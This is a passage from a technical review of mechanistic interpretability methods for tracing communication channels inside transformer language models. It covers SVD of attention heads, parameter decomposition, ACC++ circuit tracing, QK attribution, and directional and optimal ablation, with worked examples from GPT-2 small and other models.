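*Talking Heads* did not find a key-composition channel with this method. No term of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its link to the induction head 5.5, probably because this link has to carry more information. One number can indicate which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. That takes many directions, and a search for one outlying term will miss a connection spread over many. The whole-head score does detect the link, ranking 4.11 as the top key-side writer into 5.5.

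Rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use, create another difficulty for both queries and keys. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before the dot product. The matrix between the two stream vectors becomes W_Q R_τ W_Kᵀ, where R_τ is the rotation for a distance of τ tokens. A head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance instead of a single one to decompose. Value composition doesn't have this problem, because rotary embeddings don't change the OV matrix.

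Another approach is to study the queries directly while the model runs. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) does this in Llama-70B, which uses rotary embeddings. When the model has to find the fruit in a list, certain heads in its middle layers attend to the fruit from the final token. The researchers took these heads' queries from that token, before the rotation, and patched them into a run with a different list and a different question, such as which item is a vehicle. With 79 heads patched at once, the model chose the item that fitted the criterion from the first run in 86% of cases. The same heads worked almost as well for picking out people by profession (84%) but hardly at all for rhymes (4%).

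Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys. When they inserted the query and swapped the keys of two items, the model chose the wrong item, as predicted, in 78% of cases. They then let the 79 heads bring information to the final token only from the start-of-text token. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. The heads matter much less when the question comes before the list, because the model can then mark matching items as it processes them and look for the mark later.

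These experiments show that queries can carry a compact criterion that transfers to other lists. But each patch replaced a head's entire query vector, so the experiments don't show how many directions the criterion occupies or which earlier components write it.

### Inside MLP layers and single neurons

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the SVD approach to the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They looked for the terms a task needs instead of those that couple strongly to a reader. They split every QK, OV and MLP matrix and gave each term a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's output close to the original with as few terms as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, activations from an altered prompt replaced whatever the masks removed.

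On IOI, the masks kept about 9% of the terms. The reduced model's accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model, and its exact-match score was 77%. On a task whose answer must be greater than a number in the prompt, the masks kept 5% of the terms, but the exact-match score was only 33%, so a sparse set of terms isn't always faithful.

Several terms within one head did different things. In the QK matrix of name mover 9.6, the strongest term responds to the first token of the text. Another term separates names from actions, giving "Mary" a positive value and "went" a negative one. A third, ranked far lower by strength, responds to names wherever they occur. In a different task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of gender-related terms with values typical of the opposite gender. This could flip the model's choice between "he" and "she", but near-complete reversal also required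 amplifying the terms, for example twentyfold. The result shows that the terms can control the choice, but it is weaker evidence of how much they affect it at their normal size. Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the units of causation.

SVD can't split a single neuron's output any further, because the output is always a multiple of one direction. That direction may still promote several unrelated groups of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the direction using the reader, here the unembedding matrix. The method searches for a direction that stays close to the neuron's own but affects a small number of tokens strongly and the rest very little. It then excludes those tokens and searches again, 50 times per vector. The resulting channels don't have to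 be perpendicular.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B removed one channel at a time from a neuron's output vector, then inserted the edited vector into a prompt designed to make the model put its content into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87–90% less frequent in the resulting text. When a different channel of the same neuron was removed, those tokens became 14–24% more frequent on average, with large variation. The first result is close to guaranteed, since the channel promoted these tokens most. The second is more informative, because it shows that removing one channel can leave the others in place. Both results concern what the vector encodes, not what the model writes in ordinary use.

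Avrahamy and colleagues also split neurons' input directions into channels. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged.

### When do singular vectors match meaningful units?

SVD always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's own units are perpendicular. Suppose a head writes a₁ in response to b₁ and a₂ in response to b₂, with equal strength, where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular but b₁ and b₂ are 60 degrees apart. The output directions from SVD are then a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ (scaled to length 1), which mix the two functions equally. Even a tiny overlap between the inputs would give the same mixture. If the first function is three times as strong as the second, the output directions are only about 10 degrees from a₁ and a₂, but the input direction for the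 weaker function is still 33 degrees from b₂.

If two channels have equal strengths and don't overlap, the decomposition isn't unique, because any perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane is equally valid. The same problem applies to the writer with 64 equally strong output directions. Software would return an arbitrary set of 64, which would include the direction the reader responds to only by luck. SVD can isolate a channel only if its strength differs from those of its neighbours.

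So it is somewhat surprising that singular vectors are so often interpretable. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for an explanation in a small model whose features they could observe directly. A feature here is a direction that represents some property of a token. The model had 20 features in a 10-dimensional space, and one attention head that had to attend from one token to another whenever the first contained one given feature and the second contained another. After training, the top singular vectors of the head's QK matrix lined up with these two features.

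They also proved a more general result. If a head has to detect a single pair of features, then the singular vector for a feature x is proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹ x

where Σ_X is the sum of f fᵀ over all the features f that can occur in that token. If the features are spread evenly over the space, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along x. Otherwise it tilts away from directions that many other features share. This makes sense, because the best direction for detecting a feature is one that avoids interference from the others. But it means that a singular vector may be a good detector for a feature without being the feature's own direction.

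The singular vectors also aligned with the features when there were several pairs of features. During training, the features the head needed became perpendicular to each other and to the rest, which removed the obstacle in the example above. Alignment also held reasonably well when Franco and colleagues fixed the features in arrangements about as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, with the average cosine between features and singular vectors staying above 0.75.

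This is easier with a single head than in a real model, where many heads use the same stream and the features can't be arranged to suit each head separately. A head may also need more features than it has dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, some features shared a singular vector, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

No one knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for a head's preference for one token over the others in the prompt. In the heads that Pythia-160m uses for IOI, between one and four of the 64 terms were typically enough to reach the full preference. This count slightly favors the hypothesis because it can leave out terms that work against the preference. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular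 values, the concentration on a few terms disappeared, so neither the matrix's low rank nor a few large singular values can explain it. The result doesn't show whether each of these directions is a single feature or one that many features share, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Methods for tracing a circuit on a single prompt rely on the same concentration.

The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. Compression normally discards these terms, so a researcher who used the same approach to look for channels could discard the channel. This fits the result from GPT-2 small that the strongest term of each inhibition head preserved almost no inhibition.

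### Learning the parts by ablation

SVD splits a matrix using only that matrix's geometry, while parameter decomposition chooses the parts by how the model's output changes when they are removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into learned rank-one parts that don't have to be perpendicular. It describes this method as similar to an SVD with more parts than the rank of the matrix.

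At every token position, an auxiliary network gives each part a causal importance between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the part by a factor between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Some factors are random, and an optimiser picks others to change the model's output as much as possible. Training penalises any resulting change in the output, as well as high importance and frequent use.

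The factors are varied because it must be possible to ablate the unneeded parts in any combination without changing the output. Suppose the effects of two parts cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes all the unneeded parts at once could classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone would change the output, so both count as important under the stricter requirement.

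In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With the unneeded parts scaled at random, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. With only the important parts switched on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. The important parts therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

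Unlike the SVD of a single head, this method can find a part that spans several heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and they interact most strongly when the two tokens are close together. Because the model uses rotary embeddings, the team calculated this interaction separately for each distance. Removing this one interaction from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. Several heads therefore produce previous-token attention together in this model, so a channel that starts from only one of them would be incomplete.

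The parts can also identify both ends of a connection between layers. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. According to a gradient-based estimate, a part that writes in the second layer and is active inside markup and code contributes to a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets. Removing the second layer's attention output parts at "v" reduced the probability to 0.015, so the model needs what that layer writes there, but the removal doesn't test this link by itself.

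The team's most useful result for finding channels may be a warning about small circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for a minimal set of parts that preserves this prediction, first by switching off the others and then by also requiring the set to withstand harmful combinations. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set.

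| How the search treated the other parts | Parts kept | Others switched off | Others scaled at random | Others scaled to do most harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Scaled in random and harmful combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to understand. One path carries femaleness from "princess", and another detects that the verb "lost" needs an object. Together, the six predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. But an explanation based only on them would be badly incomplete, because it would omit the parts that suppress competing predictions, which the model needs whenever the competing pathways are active.

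The stricter standard is also difficult to apply because its result depends on how long the optimiser searches. When it searched for harmful factors for 20 steps, the predictions of the whole decomposition diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats. The divergence rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 25 nats after 160, at which point little of the original behaviour can be left. The team argues that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible attack, but how much it should withstand is still a matter of judgement.

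## Which channels are in use on a given prompt?

The singular directions of a head's QK matrix are the same for every prompt, but each direction's term in the attention score is a single number that depends on the two stream vectors from a particular prompt. These numbers are the starting point for finding which channels are in use.

The query side's contribution depends on the keys it is matched against. For example, in the four-layer model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one query part is active on some copula verbs (verbs like "is"). It interacts with two particular parts on the key side, and with one of these, the pair detects the word "it" followed by such a verb.

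### Keeping the terms that make up a score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use this sum to trace circuits in GPT-2 small. For one head and one pair of tokens, they compute all 64 terms. Usually a few are large and positive, and the rest are smaller, some positive and some negative. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and keep the others. Suppose the terms are 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, and adding the 6 would make the sum positive, so the rule keeps 10 and 6, which add up to 16, close to the full score of 15.

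The rule typically keeps 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. On IOI prompts, the inhibition head 8.6 uses about six terms, largely the same from prompt to prompt. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, presumably because it has to compare whole token identities. The previous-token head 4.11 mainly uses one, perhaps because its QK matrix needs only one direction to detect that two positions are adjacent. No single term stands out in 4.11's link to the induction head 5.5, but that link involves 4.11's OV matrix, which has to pass on which token was there.

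Scores were also sparse on 256 passages of general text, so the sparsity isn't specific to IOI. One weakness of the rule is that it never keeps a negative term, so it counts a signal that lowers a head's attention to a token as noise.

The next step is to find out which heads wrote along the kept directions. For each earlier head with output o, Franco and Crovella compute

contribution = Σ √σ_k (u_k · o)

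over the kept terms, using v_k instead of u_k on the key side. The square root splits each term's strength equally between the two sides. They keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure for each of those heads that puts more than half its attention on one token.

Using the whole QK matrix made many heads seem to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known inhibition heads were hard to pick out among them. Keeping only a few terms made head 8.6 stand out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also showed up for 9.9.

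Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts back from three name movers and kept only the most frequent edges. Of the heads that remained, 52% belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention, and the filtered trace included 69% of that circuit. The other heads aren't necessarily mistakes. For instance, head 2.8 attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, which the earlier study had not described.

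To test an edge, they took the part of the writer's output that lies in the reader's kept subspace and either subtracted it from the stream or added it a second time. With some exceptions, subtracting it reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, and adding it increased the lead. The changes were tiny; when they edited only the reader's input, the cosine similarity between the stream vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. Many of the traced edges therefore affect the answer. The experiment tests the link itself, which freezing a whole head can't do.

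### From scores to attention weights

Because of the softmax, a large score doesn't guarantee attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore looked for what makes a head attend to one token rather than another. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a presentation of that work, they define the problem counterfactually, as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication, or ACC. Their first version replaced the softmax with a simpler measure, the head's preference for one token over the average of the others.

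The current version, ACC++, comes from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and uses the softmax itself. On the query side it works like this:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split the stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components, including MLPs and embeddings. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of one component and one direction is a candidate signal, and a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small has about 7,600 of them.
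3. Compute what each candidate adds to the score of every position the head could attend to, and rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The key side works the same way, except that each removal applies at every position the head could attend to. Treating single directions as candidates makes sense if singular vectors often match features, as Franco and colleagues found.

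The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. At each point, candidate i gets credit in proportion to

p_s × (c_is − Σ_j p_j c_ij)

Here s is the attended position, p_j is the attention weight on position j, and c_ij is what the candidate adds to position j's score. A candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score therefore gets no credit.

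For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 0.17 for 15 tokens. The researchers based this choice on a bend in the distribution of attention weights and describe it as a heuristic. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so a circuit's size depends partly on the threshold they chose.

ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings by moving the rotation out of the QK matrix and into the stream vectors, so each head needs only one SVD instead of one for each distance between tokens. The drawback is that a fixed direction in the transformed space corresponds to a different direction in the actual stream at each position.

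ACC++ builds a circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and tracing back through every head it reaches. The table shows the average size of the IOI circuits. A node is a component at a particular token position.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160m | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
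| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals in the new circuits use a single singular direction. Removing these signals is still enough to stop the head attending, so many of the components in the older circuits were unnecessary for explaining attention.

This counterfactual is a calculation on the inputs of one head. It shows that the head would stop attending without the signals, but not that the signals alone would make it attend or that removing them would change the model's answer. To test the effect on the answer, the researchers ran separate interventions on IOI. Removing or boosting subsets of the signals changed performance more than doing the same to random signals, although the cosine similarity between the stream vectors before and after stayed close to 0.99.

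The tracing also stops at MLPs. For "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2-2B answers "Austin". In the trace, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and this head then moves "Austin" to the final position. But ACC++ can't trace what caused the MLP to write that signal.

### How the circuit changes with the prompt

ACC++ needs only one run of the model per prompt, so its developers could compare circuits across many prompts. They used IOI sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, with the correct name either first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). They measured the distance between two circuits by how many edges they share, including the singular directions each edge uses.

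GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording has no clear effect. Pythia-160m's circuits form a larger number of small groups that correspond to the wording. A single diagram of "the IOI circuit" averages over these differences.

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 is part of the circuit whether the correct name comes first or second, but the query-side signals it receives in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final word, so head 9.9 attends to the second name. The labels are vaguer when the correct name comes first, and refer to parallel or repeated structure.

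The researchers interpret this as two different upstream mechanisms. But a single position channel that takes two opposite values, like the one Merullo and colleagues had already found leading into head 9.9, would also produce a negative cosine. I suspect the two circuits differ partly because the same channel carries a different value in each.

A multilingual version of the task gave a similar mixture of shared and specific parts. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with the syntactic distance (r = 0.83) and genetic distance (r = 0.88) between the languages, but with only six pairs of languages, this is suggestive at best.

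The labels should be read with some caution. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the 40 text excerpts where it was strongest, and a judge model then decided whether the description fitted each of 20 of those excerpts and 20 random ones. To count as interpretable, a signal only needed the judge to accept its description significantly more often for the strong excerpts than for the random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

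In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even of random features. They labelled the singular vectors of heads in Llama 3.2-1B and tested some of the labels by intervention. In head 25 of layer 11, the second pair of directions matches words about festivals with words about months and holidays, while the first pair has an unrelated description involving places. The head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting the second pair's singular value to zero damaged this attention. This supports the second pair's label, but only as an explanation of where the head attends.

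### Expanding the score into learned features

The attention score can also be split without using the head's own directions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. If features f_i are active with strengths a_i at the attending position, and features f_j with strengths b_j at the attended one, then

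score = Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms with biases and errors

The researchers call this QK attribution. The sum is exact because it includes error terms for what the autoencoder did not reconstruct. To find the heads worth examining, they also calculate how much of one feature's influence on another each head carries through its OV matrix.

In one prompt, the model has read about "Aunt Sally" and has to predict "Sally" after a later "Aunt". The heads that carry "Sally" forward match both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only from the QK computation of the selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is fairly direct confirmation of a key-side channel, because the features stayed in the residual stream for all other computations. However, the intervention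 had to cover 3–10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when the attention of all other heads was frozen.

With "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention score contains two interactions. "Mary" in the query matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key match each other. The cross terms between these interactions are weak, so at least two channels are active in parallel.

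In another example, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, and the researchers compared this prompt with a version about red. Different heads attended to "banana" in the two prompts, but the features there that influenced the answer were not clearly different. One group of heads attends when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. Some of the same heads also appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, but the evidence for this comes from attention patterns and attributions, not from an intervention.

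The main advantage of features over singular directions is that their meanings carry over from one head to another. In a multiple-choice example, a "correct answer" feature determined which option the heads attended to, and moving it to a wrong option changed the model's choice. The main drawback is the error terms, which hid this feature's inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had computed it. QK attribution also explains the attention score and not the attention weight, so users have to look for competition between positions by hand.

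### Connections that are active but harmful

Tracing single prompts leaves out couplings that are always idle, but it still includes active couplings that make the prediction worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured both kinds in a one-layer transformer and calls them both interference weights.

The MLP features in that study are those of a transcoder, a network with 4,096 sparsely active units trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Turner and colleagues scored the direct weights in two ways. The first is effectiveness:

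effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the model's output probabilities p. A weight that raises every logit equally scores zero, and one that raises only a very improbable token scores close to zero. This score estimates how much the output distribution would change without the weight. The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss measured when the weight is removed, so a negative value means the weight makes the model's predictions worse on average.

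When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", other paths override the harmful weight from "IN" to "utions". That weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "T" and "E", both sensible continuations, to the top. But sometimes the largest weights are also the useful ones. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

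Another feature is active on line breaks in code, mainly because other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights into it. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but the position information that arrives directly and the position information that arrives through attention almost cancel, leaving a nearly constant sum. Both connections are real, but looking at either alone would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on position.

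The researchers measured the helpfulness of a sample of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens. Weights with very low effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful, but moderate effectiveness isn't.

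Removing interference did not make the model simple. In a larger random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Tens of millions of weights are clearly helpful, many more than the model has parameters. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that a better set would need far fewer connections.

### Learning subspaces from activations

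Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for larger units. They start from the idea that some features exclude each other. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a", so a model can store all the possible values of the previous token in one small subspace and keep it perpendicular to other subspaces.

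Their method, neighbor distance minimization, learns a rotation of the stream and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to minimize the distance, within each block, between each activation and its nearest neighbor from other inputs. Activations cluster more tightly in a block that holds one variable than in a block that mixes two independent variables, because the mixed block has to cover all their combinations. If two blocks still share too much information, the method merges them. In a toy model with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

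The training uses only activations, so it can't show whether later components read a subspace. Huang and Hahn tested this in GPT-2 small by patching one subspace at a time with its value from an altered prompt. They used five pieces of information from known circuits, four of them from IOI, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is near 0 when all subspaces matter equally and near 1 when only one matters. The learned subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of autoencoder features and 0.21 for random subspaces.

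That average includes scores adjusted for the subspaces' size and variance, and Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings using results from these same tests. In layer 8, where the inhibition heads write, the raw effects were less concentrated than with the autoencoder clusters (0.63 against 0.73 for the position of the repeated name, and 0.50 against 0.74 for its identity). I think this is evidence that the partition often finds real variables, but not that it is the best way to find this particular channel.

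Researchers named each subspace by collecting other inputs with similar activations in it. Four subspaces in layer 4 seemed to hold the current token, an earlier token, the position and the topic. These names rest only on correlations, but an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives causal evidence for a different distinction. The prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks for the field. The model gives the false answer from the prompt about 60% of the time.

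Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model has no stored facts, raised this to 100%. Patching it from a prompt with only the first mention of the name changed did not affect how often the model answered from memory. A different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying from the text. The two subspaces are evidently involved in different ways of producing an answer, although the experiment patched every token position at once and did not identify the heads that read them.

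### Swapping content between prompts

Patching can also distinguish components that carry information that varies between prompts from components that the model needs mostly for a constant contribution. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares the effects of replacing a component's output at the final token with its output from a similar prompt and of setting that output to zero. Each effect is the average squared change in the correct answer's lead, divided by twice the variance of that lead. The difference δ is the swap effect minus the zeroing effect.

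A simplified case shows what δ measures. Suppose the component adds a constant m to the lead, plus a part that varies between prompts with variance V. Swapping in an unrelated value gives an average squared change of 2V, while zeroing gives V + m². So δ is positive when the variance V is larger than the squared constant m².

In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has the largest δ on factual questions. Swapping its output was 2.31 times as disruptive as zeroing it. Guo and colleagues' swap measure ranks it first among the 24 attention and MLP blocks, while three standard importance measures rank it between ninth and thirteenth. Using donor prompts that differed in only the subject or only the relation showed what information it carries. The swap effect was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. For the attention block in layer 9,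 keeping the subject the same reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, so that block mainly carries information about the subject.

Guo and colleagues describe the first MLP as a channel for the relation, but part of the effect may simply come from the words that end the prompt. At the final token, this MLP receives little beyond that token and the first attention layer's output, and prompts about different relations often end in different words, such as "owned by" and "found in". The late layers do carry this information to the answer, since holding their outputs at their original values removed 82% of the swap's effect.

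On IOI the pattern reverses. The attention blocks in layers 9 and 10 have the largest positive δ, and the first MLP has a negative δ. Whether a block carries content therefore depends on the task. Each block writes into many directions at once, so the method narrows down where to look for a channel but doesn't isolate one.

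## How is a single direction removed, and what does its removal show?

Swapping or zeroing a block's output changes everything the block writes. Directional ablation is narrower: it removes an activation's component along a chosen direction, or within a small subspace, and leaves the rest unchanged. For one direction v of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (v · x) v

For several perpendicular directions of length 1, stacked as the columns of a matrix V, it becomes

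x′ = x − V Vᵀ x

If x = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then v · x = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6v from x leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has no component along v. A component that reads the first coordinate now receives 1.44 instead of 3, even though that coordinate's axis is 53 degrees away from v. One that reads the second coordinate receives −1.08 instead of 1. Only the third coordinate is unchanged, because its axis is perpendicular to v.

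In general, when direction v is removed from an activation x, a reader with input direction r loses (r · v)(v · x). The removal therefore affects every reader whose input direction isn't exactly perpendicular to v, and the effect grows with the size of the activation along v. A drop in performance after the removal shows that the model used something with a component along v, but v may not be the input direction of any reader.

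### Where to remove it

The same formula tests different things depending on where in the model one applies it.

| Place of removal | What disappears | What a drop in performance shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every layer | everything any component writes along v | something in the model needs v |
| One layer | what earlier components have written along v so far | something later still reads v |
| One writer's output | this writer's contribution along v | some reader needs what this writer puts there |
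| One reader's input | everything along v, for this reader only | this reader needs v, whichever component wrote it |

Removing a direction tests a particular channel only if it is removed from a writer's output or a reader's input, but each of these specifies just one end of the channel. To specify both ends, one can subtract the writer's contribution along v from the reader's input alone. Franco and Crovella tested some of their traced edges in GPT-2 small this way.

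Removing a direction at only one layer can fail to show that it matters, because a later component may write it again and earlier components may already have read it. Removing it at every layer avoids both problems but doesn't show which components write the direction and which read it.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separated two ways the model responds to prompts. Removing it cut the natural rate of one response by more than half, while a random direction of equal norm changed nothing. This is good evidence that the model needs the direction, but it doesn't identify which components communicate through it.

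Removing a direction from one head's output requires editing that output before the model adds the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that code editing the attention block's final output changes a mixture of all its heads.

Even within one head, removing a direction can remove more than the experimenter intends. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) describes an intervention that removes the direction of the current token's own value vector from each head's output. Because that output is a weighted average of values from many positions, the intervention removes what the head copies from its own position along with any part of the other values that lies in the same direction. In the models with ordinary multi-head attention, alignment with earlier positions accounted for 48–63% of the similarity between a head's output and the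 current token's value.

### What to put in its place

The formulas above set the component along v to zero. A more general version sets it to a reference value m:

x′ = x − ((v · x) − m) v

If v · x averages 2 over ordinary text, setting m = 2 in the example gives x′ = (2.64, 0.52, 2). The value read from the first coordinate now drops from 3 to 2.64, a much smaller change than the earlier drop to 1.44.

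*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of values that never occurred in training. A measure of how much a component or direction matters should capture the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

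Suppose a channel takes the value 5 on half the prompts and 7 on the other half. Zero ablation inserts 0, a value the channel never takes. Mean ablation inserts 6, which favors neither case. Resample ablation inserts the value from a randomly chosen prompt, which is correct half the time and indicates the wrong case the other half. All three remove the same information, but they change the output by different amounts. If the output depends linearly on the channel with a coefficient of 1, the average squared change is 37 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation.

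A fourth option, counterfactual ablation, replaces the value with one from a prompt that differs only in what the task depends on, such as the same IOI sentence with other names. The inserted value fits the rest of the activations better. However, someone has to design the matching prompts, and the value can still carry useful information about the original input.

Li and Janson's own method is optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that does the least harm:

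a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is always a

The loss measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. No replacement that ignores the input has a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be below the smallest of them. With a linear effect and squared error, the best constant is the mean. Real models are nonlinear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For a single direction, the search is over one number, m.

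They compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the usual methods comes from the values they insert. The methods also rank the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

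### The side effect of layer normalisation

Removing a direction also shortens the vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. In the example, the squared length falls from 14 to 7.24. Many newer models use a version of layer normalisation that divides by the root-mean-square size of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. In these models, a component that reads the third coordinate would receive a value 39% larger than before, even though the ablation didn't change that coordinate.

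To measure this effect, one can record the normalisation statistics from an intact run and reuse them in the ablated run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applied this test to GPT-2 small after removing the main name movers, which makes backup heads contribute more. With the scale frozen, 81% of that growth remained, so rescaling did not account for most of it. Rescaling had, however, hidden a decline in the other heads. Their average change went from about zero to −0.030 when the scale was frozen, compared with growth of 0.062 in the backup heads.

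The side effect is usually negligible for a random direction in a wide stream, because little of the vector lies along it, but can be large for a direction that accounts for much of the vector's length.

### Two directions that induction depends on

In the study of the communication map, Wang removes two directions from the residual stream at every token position, at the input of each layer and again before the unembedding.

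Wang finds the directions with a method called reader-writer PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Reader-writer PCA finds the directions that the model's weight matrices use most. For a direction v and a matrix X through which a component reads or writes, the squared coupling coefficient reduces to

C²(X, v) = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

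Wang adds this up over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, plus the embedding and unembedding matrices. In GPT-2 small that makes 579 matrices, and each has the same weight in the total regardless of its size. The total can be written as vᵀSv, where

S = Σ X Xᵀ / ‖X‖²

The directions with the largest totals are therefore the leading eigenvectors of S. Wang takes the top ten and keeps the two with the highest value of

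positional coupling / token coupling = C²(P, v) / C²(E, v)

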